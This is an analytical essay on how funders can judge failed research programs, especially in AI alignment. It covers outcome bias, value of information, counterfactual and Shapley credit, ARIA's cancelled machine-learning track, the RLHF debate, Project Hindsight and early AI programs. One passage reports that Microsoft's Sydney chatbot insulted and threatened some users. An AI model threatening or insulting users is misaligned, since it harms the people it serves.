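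Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count in such ratings. Seven said no, but they showed the bias too. In a later experiment on monetary gambles, students also rated a decision lower when the rejected option would have paid well. A funder could face similar criticism for declining a grant that another donor made successfully. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 people and found a larger effect than the original. The effect was still substantial among people who said that outcomes should not count.

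However, Baron and Hershey pointed out that a bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision if the judge does not know what the decision maker knew. The outcome can also improve estimates for similar decisions in future.

### If nobody wrote down the odds

The calculations above assume a 50% chance of success, but few alignment teams have published such an estimate before beginning work. A reviewer can instead try a range of starting probabilities and see whether the verdict changes. The table shows the results for the same pilot.

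| Chance the approach works | Value of continuing without a pilot | Value of the pilot | Result that changes the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −$20m | $6.4m | Pass |
| 30% | −$10m | $11.6m | Pass |
| 50% | $10m | $12m | Fail |
| 60% | $20m | $7.2m | Fail |
| 80% | $40m | $0 | Neither |

The $8 million pilot was worth funding if the funder put the chance of success between about 23% and 58%, while the $15 million pilot was worth funding only between about 37% and 44%. A reviewer can therefore conclude, without knowing the funder's exact estimate, that the $8 million pilot was probably reasonable and the $15 million pilot probably was not.

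A range can still be too wide to help. If the old emails and proposals are consistent with any starting estimate from 25% to 75%, the pilot might have been worth almost $17 million or nothing at all. The value of its failure also depends on that estimate, because someone who started at 30% would have stopped without the pilot and so saved nothing when it failed. To narrow the range, a reviewer could show the original proposal to experts who do not know how the project ended, much as Fischhoff used students who had not read the ending. Such experts may be hard to find in a field as small as alignment research.

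### If success has no agreed price

There is no accepted way to put a dollar value on a working alignment method. Conservation managers can measure benefits by counting frogs, and health economists can use quality-adjusted life years, which combine how long people live with how well. But alignment researchers disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, how much a given method would reduce the risk, and what that reduction would be worth, so estimates can differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

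One way around this is a break-even calculation, which works out how valuable success would need to be for the project to make sense. If the chance of success stays at 50% and the cost of continuing at $40 million, the $8 million pilot is worth buying when success is worth between $65 million and $140 million. The $15 million pilot is worth at most $14 million, whatever the value of success, so a reviewer could reject it without settling what alignment is worth.

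The $140 million upper limit exists because 20% of approaches that work fail the pilot, and mistakenly abandoning one loses more when success is worth more. Above $220 million, the funder should continue even after a failure, so the pilot is worth nothing. Someone who thinks a working method could prevent a global catastrophe might conclude that a failed pilot should never stop the research.

That conclusion leaves out the other research the same $40 million could fund. If several approaches might prevent the catastrophe, a failed pilot is valuable because it helps the funder move money to a better one. It therefore makes more sense to measure the value of success against the funder's other options than in ordinary dollars. In the example, a value of $100 million would mean that success does as much good as $100 million of the funder's typical grants. The funder then doesn't have to price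 a catastrophe, but it still has to compare very different kinds of research, and it may not know how much good its typical grants do.

Break-even figures can also make almost any project look good. A dozen researchers working for a year at $500,000 each, the figure Arb Research assumed for AI companies, would cost $6 million. That is probably too high for a nonprofit project like Redwood's, but it is still only 1.5% of the roughly $400 million that Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025. A claim that a project improved later grants by 1.5% is credible only if someone can name grants or research plans that changed because of it, since such a small improvement is easy to assume of any serious project.

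### Knowledge that changes no decision

Value of information seems an unfair measure of basic science. When the pilot passes, the funder's confidence in the approach rises from 50% to 89%, but this result is worth zero under the formula because the funder would have continued anyway. A theoretical result that nobody can use yet is also worth zero.

A fuller estimate also counts other funders' decisions. If two other funders were each about to spend $40 million on the same approach, with the same beliefs, a failed pilot whose results reached them in time would be worth three times $21.8 million, or about $65 million. Knowledge can also have option value, the benefit of being able to make a better choice later if the occasion arises. A 10% chance that one more funder will face the same decision adds about $2.2 million to the value of the failure.

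Option value is easy to exaggerate, because anyone can imagine a future decision that a piece of research might improve. A reviewer can ask who would make the decision, roughly when, and what they would do differently. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) also limits how much research can be worth to each decision. These checks may be unfair to very general research, since the people who end up using a theory may work on problems that nobody has thought of yet.

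Another answer is to value accurate beliefs for their own sake. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* explains that the method also covers estimation, where the benefit is a more precise estimate instead of a better choice. Parsons and colleagues used this approach to compare sources of data on the number of people who inject drugs in Ukraine. Under their error measure, the value of new data is the square of the change in the estimate. Both possible results in the pilot example count as knowledge by this measure. A pass moves the probability by 39 points and scores 0.15, while a failure moves it by 32 points and scores 0.10.

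These scores are not in dollars, so they cannot show whether $8 million was a fair price. A large change of mind also scores the same whether the question is trivial or important. The scores are more useful for comparing several studies of one question than for deciding whether to pay for any of them.

### Judging one bet or the whole portfolio

A hits-based funder may object to having its bets judged one at a time, since it never expected all of them to succeed. The pilot example gives this objection some support. A single $8 million pilot has a 45% chance of passing, which would make it look like a waste of money. If a funder buys ten such pilots for ten unrelated approaches, there is only about a 10% chance that the combined results are worth less than the $80 million cost. Judging pilots as a group also makes bad purchases easier to spot. A single $15 million pilot looks worthwhile in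 hindsight 55% of the time, but a group of ten does so only about 27% of the time.

Some reviews of medical research estimate returns for whole fields. *Estimating the returns to United Kingdom publicly funded musculoskeletal disease research* draws together studies of three fields: heart disease, cancer, and diseases of the bones, joints and muscles. It reports annual returns of 7% to 10% from the value of better health alone. Including wider benefits to the economy would raise this to 24% to 27%. These figures include the cost of research that led nowhere, so they are a fairer test of public funding than a list of famous successes.

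A portfolio with good overall returns can include grants that were never worth making. A funder that knows only the average return cannot tell which kinds of project to repeat, and one lucky success may offset years of careless choices. Alignment funders also have few large bets to average over, and these are often related. Several teams may rely on the same assumption about how future AI systems will work, so all their projects fail if it is wrong. A tenth pilot may then be worth almost nothing, because the first nine have already shown that the assumption is wrong. A funder can reasonably ask critics to judge its skill by the whole portfolio, but it should still be able to explain why each large bet was worth its price when it was made.

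## What would have been learned without the program?

If a funder skips a pilot, another team asking similar questions will usually find out eventually whether the approach works. The pilot calculations left this out by assuming that the funder would never know. A program's counterfactual value is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. For most findings, the main difference is that the result came sooner, so the program deserves credit for the months or years it saved and for any decisions that went better because people knew earlier.

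### Discoveries that someone else would have made

The sociologist Robert Merton made the classic case that most discoveries do not depend on the person who made them. In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, Merton (1961) argued that several people normally make the same discovery independently, and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. The blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science* illustrates this with Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished that other scientists later made without knowing of his work. For example, Cavendish worked out how electric force weakens with distance in the early 1770s, more than ten years before Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published the same law.

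Many discoveries have only one known discoverer, which Merton's critics could cite against him. According to an essay in the London Review of Books, he replied that these were "merely forestalled multiples". Once one scientist publishes, rivals have little reason to finish the same work, so nobody sees how close they were. Scientists' anxiety about being first suggests that they expect to be beaten. Alfred Russel Wallace, for example, very nearly beat Charles Darwin to natural selection.

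More recent evidence broadly supports Merton. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that had independently displaced the same earlier work in later authors' citations. It found that breakthroughs tend to have more than one independent discoverer. This is a rough measure, because two papers can displace the same older one without reporting the same finding. Merton had also modelled the number of independent discoverers as a Poisson distribution, which describes random events that occur at a steady average rate. Li and colleagues found a long-tailed distribution instead, which suggests that an average would be a poor guide to any particular discovery.

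For a retrospective, the main limit of Merton's argument is that it leaves open when someone else would have made the same discovery. In alignment research, only one or two other teams may have been able to run the same test. They might also drop a failed approach without reporting it, and then nobody else would learn from it.

### A result two years early

Suppose that several labs together spend $10 million a year on an approach that doesn't work, and they stop when a $12 million program shows this. If they would otherwise have continued for ten years, the program saved them $100 million. But if another team would have shown the same thing two years later, the program saved only $20 million, which is still more than it cost, but by a much smaller margin.

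The break-even point is 1.2 years, so a reviewer only needs to know whether the other team was more than about 14 months behind. Interviews with rival teams, or their grant proposals from the time, might settle that.

If the reviewer is still unsure, the answer depends heavily on the chance that nobody else would have noticed. Suppose there was a 50% chance of a rival result after two years, a 30% chance of one after six months, and a 20% chance of none for ten years. The expected saving is 0.5 × $20 million + 0.3 × $5 million + 0.2 × $100 million, or $31.5 million. Almost two-thirds of that comes from the 20% chance of no rival result for ten years, which is the easiest number for the program's supporters to exaggerate.

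Early knowledge can matter more if a large decision falls within the time gained. If a funder was going to commit $40 million to the approach one year after the program's result, the program prevented that too, but if the commitment was due in the third year, the rival result would have prevented it anyway.

A full comparison also includes what the researchers would otherwise have done. The $12 million cost accounts for what the money would typically have produced, but an unusually able team might have produced much more with it. If the same people would otherwise have produced work worth $25 million, the program left the world $5 million worse off despite saving $20 million. Buck Shlegeris made this kind of complaint about interpretability research. The alternative is hard to value, but a reviewer can at least ask which other projects the team considered and what its members did before and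 after the program.

### When two funders claim the same result

Large programs often have several funders, and each may take credit for the whole result. Suppose funders A and B jointly pay for the program that saved $20 million, and neither could have afforded it alone. The program would not have existed without A, so A's counterfactual value is $20 million, and the same is true of B. Both figures are correct, but adding them counts $40 million of benefits from a program that produced $20 million.

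This can lead to bad spending. If the program had cost $30 million and each funder had paid half, each could have said that it spent $15 million to gain $20 million, even though together they would have lost $10 million.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the total so that the shares add up. It imagines the funders joining one at a time, works out how much each adds on arrival, and averages over every possible order. With two funders, A's share is:

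φ(A) = ½ × v(A) + ½ × [v(A and B) − v(B)]

Here v is the value that a given set of funders could produce without the others. If both funders are essential, whoever joins first adds nothing and whoever joins second adds $20 million, so each gets $10 million. The table shows how the shares change in other situations.

| Situation | A alone | B alone | Together | Counterfactual value of A and B | Shapley value of A and B |
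|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are essential | $0 | $0 | $20m | $20m and $20m | $10m and $10m |
| A could run a smaller version | $8m | $0 | $20m | $20m and $12m | $14m and $6m |
| Either would have paid for everything | $20m | $20m | $20m | $0 and $0 | $10m and $10m |

In the last row, counterfactual value goes wrong in the opposite direction. The program would still have happened if either funder alone had declined to pay, so neither gets any credit, although together they paid for everything.

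The Shapley value is better for sharing credit than for deciding what to fund. If A is certain to pay for the whole program, B should spend its money elsewhere, even though the formula would give B $10 million of credit for joining. The formula also requires a guess about what every combination of funders would have achieved, and ten funders have more than a thousand combinations. A reviewer may do better to report the total once and describe each funder's part in words.

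### ARIA's cancelled machine-learning track

ARIA, the British agency funding research on AI with provable safety guarantees, had to make a counterfactual judgement before it spent most of the money. In its Safeguarded AI programme, ARIA originally planned to use these systems in settings such as power grids. It hoped that a successful demonstration would help persuade the world to use powerful AI only behind verifiable "gatekeeper" systems. One part of the programme would build the mathematical tools, another would develop AI that could use them, and a third would apply both to real problems.

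ARIA planned to fund the machine-learning part through a single £18 million grant to a non-profit, which would run from early 2026 to the end of 2027. It wanted the recipient to have strong security and an independent board. Applicants also had to find at least £3.6 million from other funders. Their proposals could include up to 40 pages on the organisation and up to ten on the technical plan.

ARIA stopped the selection shortly before applications closed on 1 October. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview ARIA published on 28 November, programme director David Dalrymple recalled telling two colleagues that he would probably choose no team. The agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised this was possible so late, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive. ARIA seems to have made the decision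 about two months before it published this explanation.

Dalrymple's reason was that he now expected many of the grant's target abilities to arrive soon "by default", as AI companies improved their general models. Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected. If the companies would reach the same point by mid-2027, it would have made little sense to pay £18 million for a team starting in early 2026, which could bring the result forward by a year at most, and probably by much less.

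The forecast looks right about the general direction. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the programme's revised thesis, cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line scientific software package without human help. The test's designers estimated that this would take an engineer between 2 and 17 weeks. But general programming differs from training a controller for a power grid and proving it safe. Since ARIA never ran the track, nobody can compare the companies' progress with what a dedicated team would have done.

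ARIA had wanted the grant to produce a new kind of AI organisation as well as new techniques. Better models would not supply that organisation, and companies competing for customers have little reason to create one. Ammann, who later took over from Dalrymple as director, gives a further reason for the change: timely international agreement on gatekeeper systems had become less likely. That made an organisation designed around them less useful, which partly answers this objection.

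ARIA could have learned more before stopping. Its call had asked applicants to predict their progress over two years, allowing for general improvements in AI, and ARIA's decision to stop depended on almost exactly that question. The applicants had presumably done most of the writing by then, so comparing their answers would have taken ARIA little effort. It is also fair to ask why the agency opened the call in June 2025, when several of the surprising models were already out.

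According to Ammann, ARIA kept the £18 million in the programme and moved it into the mathematical tools, which it is making open source and designing for large numbers of AI agents instead of human mathematicians. By May 2026 the tools were fully funded, while some of the money for applications was still unallocated. ARIA also let its existing projects on physical systems finish but dropped a planned second round, and turned towards cybersecurity. In its current call, it funds teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team then tries to break the software.

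Every ARIA programme is supposed to pursue something "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention". The machine-learning track failed this test, and it is not clear that the tools pass it. If AI agents are improving so quickly, they may soon be able to build much of this software for anyone who asks. Ammann argues that existing proof software was designed for people and that nobody has yet combined the necessary pieces. That is a good reason to expect the tools to be useful, but a weaker reason to expect that nobody else would build them by the end of 2027.

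The preliminary phase probably produced little new knowledge about machine learning. ARIA set aside £1 million for teams to write full proposals, most of which would have been about governance, security and funding. Dalrymple mentions no findings from this work in his account of the decision. The teams may have produced useful plans for a non-profit AI laboratory, and some members may go on to work together, but those benefits are hard to trace.

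Still, the £1 million, about 5% of the track's total budget, let ARIA wait before committing the other £18 million and change its mind cheaply when its forecast changed. ARIA's budget does not include some of the burden on applicants, including the time they spent writing proposals and looking for other funders. The technical idea remains untested.

### Did training from human feedback mainly speed up AI?

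Producing a result sooner can do harm as well as good. In alignment research, the longest-running dispute over which it did is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers use the second model's scores to train the first. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017, as a step towards supervising AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch in late 2022.

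RLHF worked, so it is not a failed bet in the ordinary sense. Critics argue that it failed at its purpose because it did more to make AI profitable than to make it safe. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, made this case in the most detail in a series of retrospectives. *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) describes how researchers who said they were working on alignment helped build the first chatbots at all three leading companies. Some of them joined OpenAI's WebGPT project hoping to make models more honest, and WebGPT was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. DeepMind's Sparrow contributed to Gemini, and Anthropic presented the forerunner of Claude as a "laboratory for alignment". RLHF was supposed to lead to better methods of supervision, but in Ngo's view "this next thing never came".

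Ngo argues that the field set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities, did the reverse, and has not faced up to it. He does not claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) had already defended the work, arguing that researchers cannot make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have tried the basic solutions, and that more ambitious methods use the same technical ingredients. He also argued that companies would have adopted RLHF eventually. In a footnote he added later, he made a "wild" guess that all his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

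Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the essay appeared, thought the effect was much larger. He estimated that ChatGPT alone had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and that RLHF deserved most of the credit. Christiano at first called this unreasonable because, if every important event received that much credit, the effects would add up to far more than the total. Another commenter replied that counterfactual effects can do that, as when a company needs both of its founders.

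Part of the disagreement was about definitions. Habryka was counting all AI investment in 2023, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of only 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted this. He then guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought forward artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can, by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks. Both guesses are intuitions, but they are much closer together than the two positions had seemed in the argument.

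#### How much did RLHF matter to ChatGPT?

Christiano thought that ChatGPT would have done about as well if OpenAI had only trained it to imitate good conversations. But Ngo cites OpenAI's finding that its raters preferred a small model trained with RLHF to a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times as large, which he takes to have had only imitation training. The researcher Beth Barnes pointed out, however, that the small model may have learned the tastes of the particular people who rated it.

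Habryka and Ngo also point to Microsoft's first Bing chatbot, Sydney, which apparently had no RLHF and insulted and threatened some of its users in early 2023. But other commenters noted that Sydney was also worse than earlier models without RLHF, so Microsoft may have trained it badly. Overall, the evidence suggests that RLHF mattered more to ChatGPT than Christiano allowed, mainly because it prevented embarrassing answers. The evidence does not show that ChatGPT would have failed without RLHF, since the free and simple chat interface was also new.

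#### Would someone else have done it?

Christiano's strongest candidate for a replacement was John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist whose team built ChatGPT. Habryka answered that Schulman was partly motivated by safety too, and might have held back if others had argued that RLHF would speed up AI. Ngo similarly argues that, across the field, the rivals who might have built a chatbot first were often other people who said they cared about alignment.

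This resembles the case in which either funder would have paid for everything. A colleague would have done any one researcher's work, so each researcher's counterfactual effect is close to zero, but the group's effect may be large. To judge the field as a whole, a reviewer has to ask when people outside it would have developed RLHF. Christiano thinks they would have once it became commercially important. That seems likely given how much money was at stake, but nobody has a good estimate of how much later that would have been.

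Arriving early also brings forward harms as well as benefits. If RLHF arrived t years early, and each year brought benefits b and harms h, its net value was t × (b − h). A smaller t brings this value closer to zero but cannot make a harmful project beneficial. One commenter on Ngo's essay called it "a kind of accounting fraud" to count the benefits of acting early but not the harms. Christiano accepts the underlying principle. When a reader suggested that inevitable work must be neutral, he replied that doing things sooner is the main effect of most science and engineering.

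Christiano also argued that holding back RLHF would have done less good than critics expect, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and progress would have been more sudden once they realised their mistake. Ngo replies that alignment researchers have used this argument to justify speeding up almost every input to AI, which leaves little to slow it down later. A defender can answer that what matters is how fast AI improves once it is close to being dangerous, regardless of when that happens. Neither side can test its claim, because no one can observe what would have happened if ChatGPT had come later.

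#### What did the early start achieve?

Sam Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising advanced AI, told Ngo that he might reconsider his own career if someone showed that this kind of work had made things worse, but he first wanted a careful estimate of its benefits. He argued that today's models could cause far more havoc than they do, and that people can still read much of their reasoning. Ngo replied that such an estimate would depend on counterfactuals that nobody can reliably evaluate, and that many of the good developments were luck.

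Ngo's caution is reasonable, but it also weakens his own case. He can show from the record that alignment researchers helped build the leading chatbots, but to show that their work mainly did harm, he would need the kind of estimate he thinks is impossible.

The historical record is also biased towards people who acted. Jan Kulveit, whose research group in Prague studies systems of many interacting AI agents, wrote that in early 2023 his group discussed several promising ways to get more out of language models. The group chose not to publish or pursue them, and then struggled to raise money and keep staff. Kulveit complained that people get almost no credit for steps they did not take. A funder that wanted to reward such restraint would have trouble verifying it, because anyone can claim to have held back a good idea.

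The best evidence about the benefits comes from Christiano, who wanted RLHF early so that researchers could move on to more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. He expected these methods to start giving interesting results on fairly small models, but he underestimated the size needed by a factor of about 100. In his exchange with Habryka, he called this the most convincing argument against the work's impact, because he could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that suited the models of the day. The early start was therefore worth less to alignment than he had expected.

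## What have other sciences learned from reviewing failed programs?

The argument over RLHF is hard to settle partly because there is only one history of AI. Medicine and weapons research have many more projects to compare, and reviewers have had decades to see what came of them. Some reviewers trace a success back to the research behind it. Others follow a set of grants forward, which lets them count failures as well.

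### Tracing successes back to their sources

In 1965 the US Defense Department wanted to know what it was getting for its spending on science and technology, which had come to about $10 billion since the Second World War. *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) describes how teams of specialists searched 20 pieces of military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes, a howitzer and a cargo plane, for technology that earlier equipment of the same kind had lacked. They asked the engineers where each new technique came from, then asked that source the same question, and so on until they reached whoever had the original idea. They counted each idea, together with the first work to test it, as one "event", and documented 710 of them.

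In 61% of events, the researchers were trying to meet the needs of a specific system. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who led the project, published the best-known result in the journal *Science* in 1967. They classed 9% of events as science and the rest as technology. They classed only 0.3%, about two of the 710 events, as undirected science, which researchers do for its own sake. The final report also traced 95% of the knowledge to work that the Defense Department had paid for directly or indirectly, although other funders had provided nearly 40% of the money. According to the National Academies, Congress and the armed services reacted quickly to the early findings, and controls on military research tightened over the following years.

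The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of America's basic research, commissioned *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES. The study covered five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (a material used in computer memory) and matrix isolation (a way of trapping unstable molecules so that chemists can study them). About 70% of the events behind them were "non-mission" research, which scientists had done without a particular use in mind.

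#### Why the two studies disagreed

The usual explanation is that Hindsight covered too short a period. Its teams ignored everything before 1945, while TRACES went back to the 1850s and began the history of ferrites with crystal chemistry in 1895. In TRACES, 70% of the non-mission research events happened at least 20 years before the innovation appeared, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones.

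However, the time limit explains only part of the gap. If TRACES had counted only the last 20 years before each innovation, 21 of the 70 non-mission events in every 100 would remain, along with between 19 and 30 of the others. Non-mission research would then make up 41% to 53% of the total. Even with a ten-year limit, it would make up at least a quarter, far more than 0.3%.

Most of the remaining difference probably comes from what each study counted. Hindsight counted only things that a new weapon had and its predecessor lacked. It would have excluded Maxwell's equations even without a time limit, because they made both generations of radar possible. TRACES chose products that were new in kind and followed each one only until it first appeared, so it left out the later engineering improvements that Hindsight was designed to find. The TRACES teams also sorted their own events into categories,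 using less detailed rules than Hindsight's.

The two studies therefore answered different questions. Hindsight showed where improvements to existing weapons came from over a decade or two, while TRACES showed where a few entirely new products came from over a century. Isenson warned that Hindsight could not support valid conclusions about the long-term value of undirected research, but the 0.3% figure became better known than his warning. Each result also suited the agency that paid for the study. The choice of cases and definitions was enough to produce these results without falsification.

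Hindsight's methods were fairly reliable in the narrower sense that separate teams using them got similar results. Two teams studied the Mark 46 torpedo independently, and one investigated almost 40% more events than the other. Its list included about 90% of the events on the shorter list, and both lists showed much the same pattern of costs and funders. Two reviewers of a failed alignment project could likewise agree closely because both had accepted the same misleading definition of success.

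Medical researchers had a similar dispute. In 1976 Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps published a study of the ten most important recent advances in treating heart and lung disease. According to Speaking of Research's *In defense of “The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science”* (2010), they and their consultants examined about 4,000 articles, judged 2,500 essential to the advances, and analysed 529 key articles in more detail. Of these 529, 41% reported work that had no clinical aim at the time, and 62% reported basic research. The second figure is higher because Comroe and Dripps counted any study of biological mechanisms as basic, even if its subjects were patients.

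Funders around the world cited the 62% figure in support of laboratory science. Times Higher Education's *Key basic research study proves fatally ambiguous* (2003) reported that Jonathan Grant of RAND, a research institute, had re-examined the study and found its method too ambiguous to rely on. Grant and two colleagues also used citations to trace the research behind five advances in the care of newborn babies. They classed between 2% and 21% of it as basic, depending on the method. Such a wide range within one study suggests that the result depends at least as much on the definitions as on the history, although newborn care and heart medicine may also differ in how much they draw on basic research.

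#### Why tracing back misses failures

All three studies began with things that worked, so they could not show how often any kind of research succeeds. If 90% of useful ideas come from applied projects, applied research may be unusually productive, or it may have received 90% of the funding. Hindsight had the funding figures to check this for one comparison. Universities, companies and military laboratories each produced about the share of events that their share of the funding would predict, so none stood out as more efficient.

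Elsewhere the project's conclusions went beyond its evidence. Isenson assumed that the management methods most common among the successes failed less often than other methods, but his teams had never counted the failures under any of them. Hindsight's final report describes successful inventors as cautious people who rarely changed employers or divorced, without comparing them with less successful colleagues in the same laboratories. It also gives at least four examples of researchers who broke with sceptical peers, found new funding and produced a dominant technology. A hits-based funder might find those examples encouraging, but nobody knows how many other researchers broke with their peers, found new funding and achieved nothing.

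Isenson considered studying failures but decided against it. He thought failure was extremely hard to define, since disproving one hypothesis may be as important as proving another. His example was the Navaho, a cruise missile that never entered service but had been a "most prolific source of useful technology". From this he concluded that studying unsuccessful weapons would reveal little about poor research management.

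The Navaho seems to better support the opposite conclusion. If some cancelled programs contribute a lot to later ones, it would be useful to know which ones do and why. One of Hindsight's 20 successes, the Hound Dog missile, borrowed heavily from the Navaho's design. Tracing back from a success can therefore reveal that a failed program contributed something, but not whether the contribution was worth the program's cost or how many other cancelled programs contributed nothing.

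The project also tried to calculate a return on research spending but had made little progress by the time it reported. More than 80% of its events had found uses in more than one weapon system, so the teams would have had to divide each event's cost among those systems. A weapon's improvement also came from many advances working together, so it was hard to value any one of them. The same difficulties arise when several funders claim credit for one result, but here there were hundreds of contributors.

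### Following grants forward

Reviewers can avoid starting from successes by choosing a set of grants before they know how each one turned out. In the 1990s, Martin Buxton and Stephen Hanney of Brunel University developed the Payback framework for doing this in health research. A reviewer follows each project from the choice of topic through its funding, research and publications to any effect on policy, medical practice and health. The framework sorts the benefits into five categories:

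- knowledge, mainly in the form of publications
- benefits to future research, such as trained staff, new methods and better-chosen questions
- better-informed policies and new products
- improvements in health and health services
- wider economic benefits

The second category is the most useful for a failed project, because a team can miss its goal and still leave behind people, tools and a clearer idea of what to try next. Redwood's switch to simpler tasks after its injury classifier would fall into this category.

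Project Retrosight applied the framework to 29 grants for research on heart disease and stroke in Australia, Canada and Britain. According to RAND's *New Report Helps Inform Decisions about How Science Should Be Funded* (2011), funders had awarded the grants 15 to 20 years earlier, which left time for effects on patients to appear. Over that period, clinical research had more effect on society, while basic research had more effect on other academics' work. A grant's academic success did not predict its wider benefits, and a minority of the projects produced most of the economic benefits. Pollitt, Wooding and colleagues published the individual case studies in *Project Retrosight* (2011), so readers can examine the evidence behind the comparison.

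With 29 grants, one or two exceptional projects could change the results, and 15 to 20 years may have been too short for some of the basic research to reach patients. The method also tends to miss when a well-run failure keeps other people from repeating it, which may be its greatest benefit. A laboratory that drops its own plan after reading a negative result may never publish anything about the decision, so a reviewer who follows citations wouldn't find it. The reviewer would have to ask other teams what they had planned.

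### Two AI programs that missed their goals

Reviews of a single failed program can go into more detail, but they often depend on poor records. When the NSF and the research institute SRI studied products that had failed commercially, they had to rely mainly on press reports, because researchers have written far less about failed products than about successful ones. Two large government AI programs are exceptions, and people have argued about both for more than 30 years.

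#### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry set out to build computers that could reason. The computers would use many processors in parallel to run programs written in formal logic, and the planners hoped people would eventually be able to talk to them in ordinary language. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, put the cost over ten years at ¥54.15 billion, about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. The team built working parallel machines and an operating system for them, but nothing close to a computer that could hold a conversation.

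The reviews have differed greatly. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven called the original plan the most valuable part. He wrote that the organisers had brought together Japan's leading experts, collected the best information from around the world, built a consensus and passed the result on to industry. This may be true, but it is weak support for the project as a whole, because the organisers had the plan in 1982, before they spent most of the money, and could have had that benefit for a small fraction of the cost.

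Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, defended the project against critics who said it had produced no commercial results. They argued that its purpose was basic research for the benefit of the international community, and that it was never meant to make Japanese industry more competitive. "Never" seems too strong, because a ministry of trade and industry ran the program and its plan went "especially to Japanese industry", in Treleaven's words. But the defence has some merit, since a basic research program can achieve a good deal without commercial results.

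Later judgments have been harsher. Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* calls the project a "disastrous failure" and reports that few people wanted the software even after the ministry gave it away. It also describes a plan to commercialise the machines by 1991, which is hard to reconcile with Nakamura and Shibuya's account. Some writers date the project's end to 1992, while others include a smaller follow-on project that ran until March 1995. Some people abroad were still curious when the main project ended. Kahaner (1993) wrote *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, a further report from the US Navy's research office in Tokyo, because he kept receiving questions about the project.

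The project combined several ideas that should be judged separately. The special-purpose hardware did badly because ordinary processors improved so quickly that few customers had a reason to buy it. ARIA later feared a similar outcome for its machine-learning track. Programming in formal logic did not lead to computers that converse, which came later from systems that learned from large amounts of text. But developers now train those systems on thousands of processors working in parallel, so the planners were right about parallelism. A reviewer in 1992 would have had trouble telling which of the project's ideas had failed.

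#### DARPA's Strategic Computing program

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started the Strategic Computing program in 1983, partly in response to Japan. Over ten years, it spent an extra $1 billion on chips, computer designs and AI software, which it expected to combine into machine intelligence. It planned three demonstrations: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. The standard history of the program is Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002).

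DARPA's Strategic Computing program did not produce machine intelligence. By the late 1980s, new managers at DARPA doubted that its AI software was more than clever programming, and they moved money towards faster computers in general. Roland and Shiman credited the program with real technical advances but concluded that the parts never connected as planned. A program that needs several teams to succeed at about the same time can fail even when each team does useful work.

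Some of the work looks better now than it did when the program ended. In 1985 the self-driving vehicle covered about a kilometre of road at roughly 3 kilometres an hour, steering with the help of a video camera. Related work at Carnegie Mellon University continued for decades, and many of the engineers who later built driverless cars trained there. But this knowledge could also have come from research outside DARPA. By 1987 Ernst Dickmanns and his colleagues in Munich had a van that could drive itself along an empty motorway at more than 90 kilometres an hour. The American program's counterfactual value was therefore smaller than a reader would conclude from a history of American driverless cars.

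Supporters also point to DART, a planning tool that the US military used to organise transport during the Gulf War of 1990–1991. DARPA officials later claimed that its savings had repaid everything the agency had spent on AI in 30 years. The agency was judging its own spending, and the claim holds only if planners would have done much worse without DART.

In both countries, opinions of the program shifted decades later because of events its managers could not have foreseen. Driverless cars made Strategic Computing look wiser, and the success of machine learning made the Fifth Generation project look more misguided. These events are useful evidence about the ideas, but using them to judge the original decisions would be outcome bias.

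### How AstraZeneca reviewed its own failures

The clearest example of a retrospective that changed practice comes from the drug company AstraZeneca. Cook and colleagues (2014) reviewed the company's small-molecule drug projects from 2005 to 2010 in *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline*. They included both closed and ongoing projects so they could compare the two.

Safety problems caused 82% of the closures that happened before human trials began. In the later phase II trials, which test a drug on a moderate number of patients, the main problem was that the drugs did not work. Some of these failures might have been predictable. When human genetic evidence linked a drug's target to the disease, 73% of projects were still active or had succeeded in phase II, compared with 43% of projects without such evidence. These are not success rates, because an active project may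 still fail.

Cook and colleagues turned their findings into five questions for each project: whether it had the right target, tissue, safety profile, patients and commercial potential. They also criticised the company's earlier habit of setting goals for the number of drug candidates, which encouraged teams to push weak ones forward. The company began asking for stronger evidence early and encouraged staff to look for reasons to stop a project.

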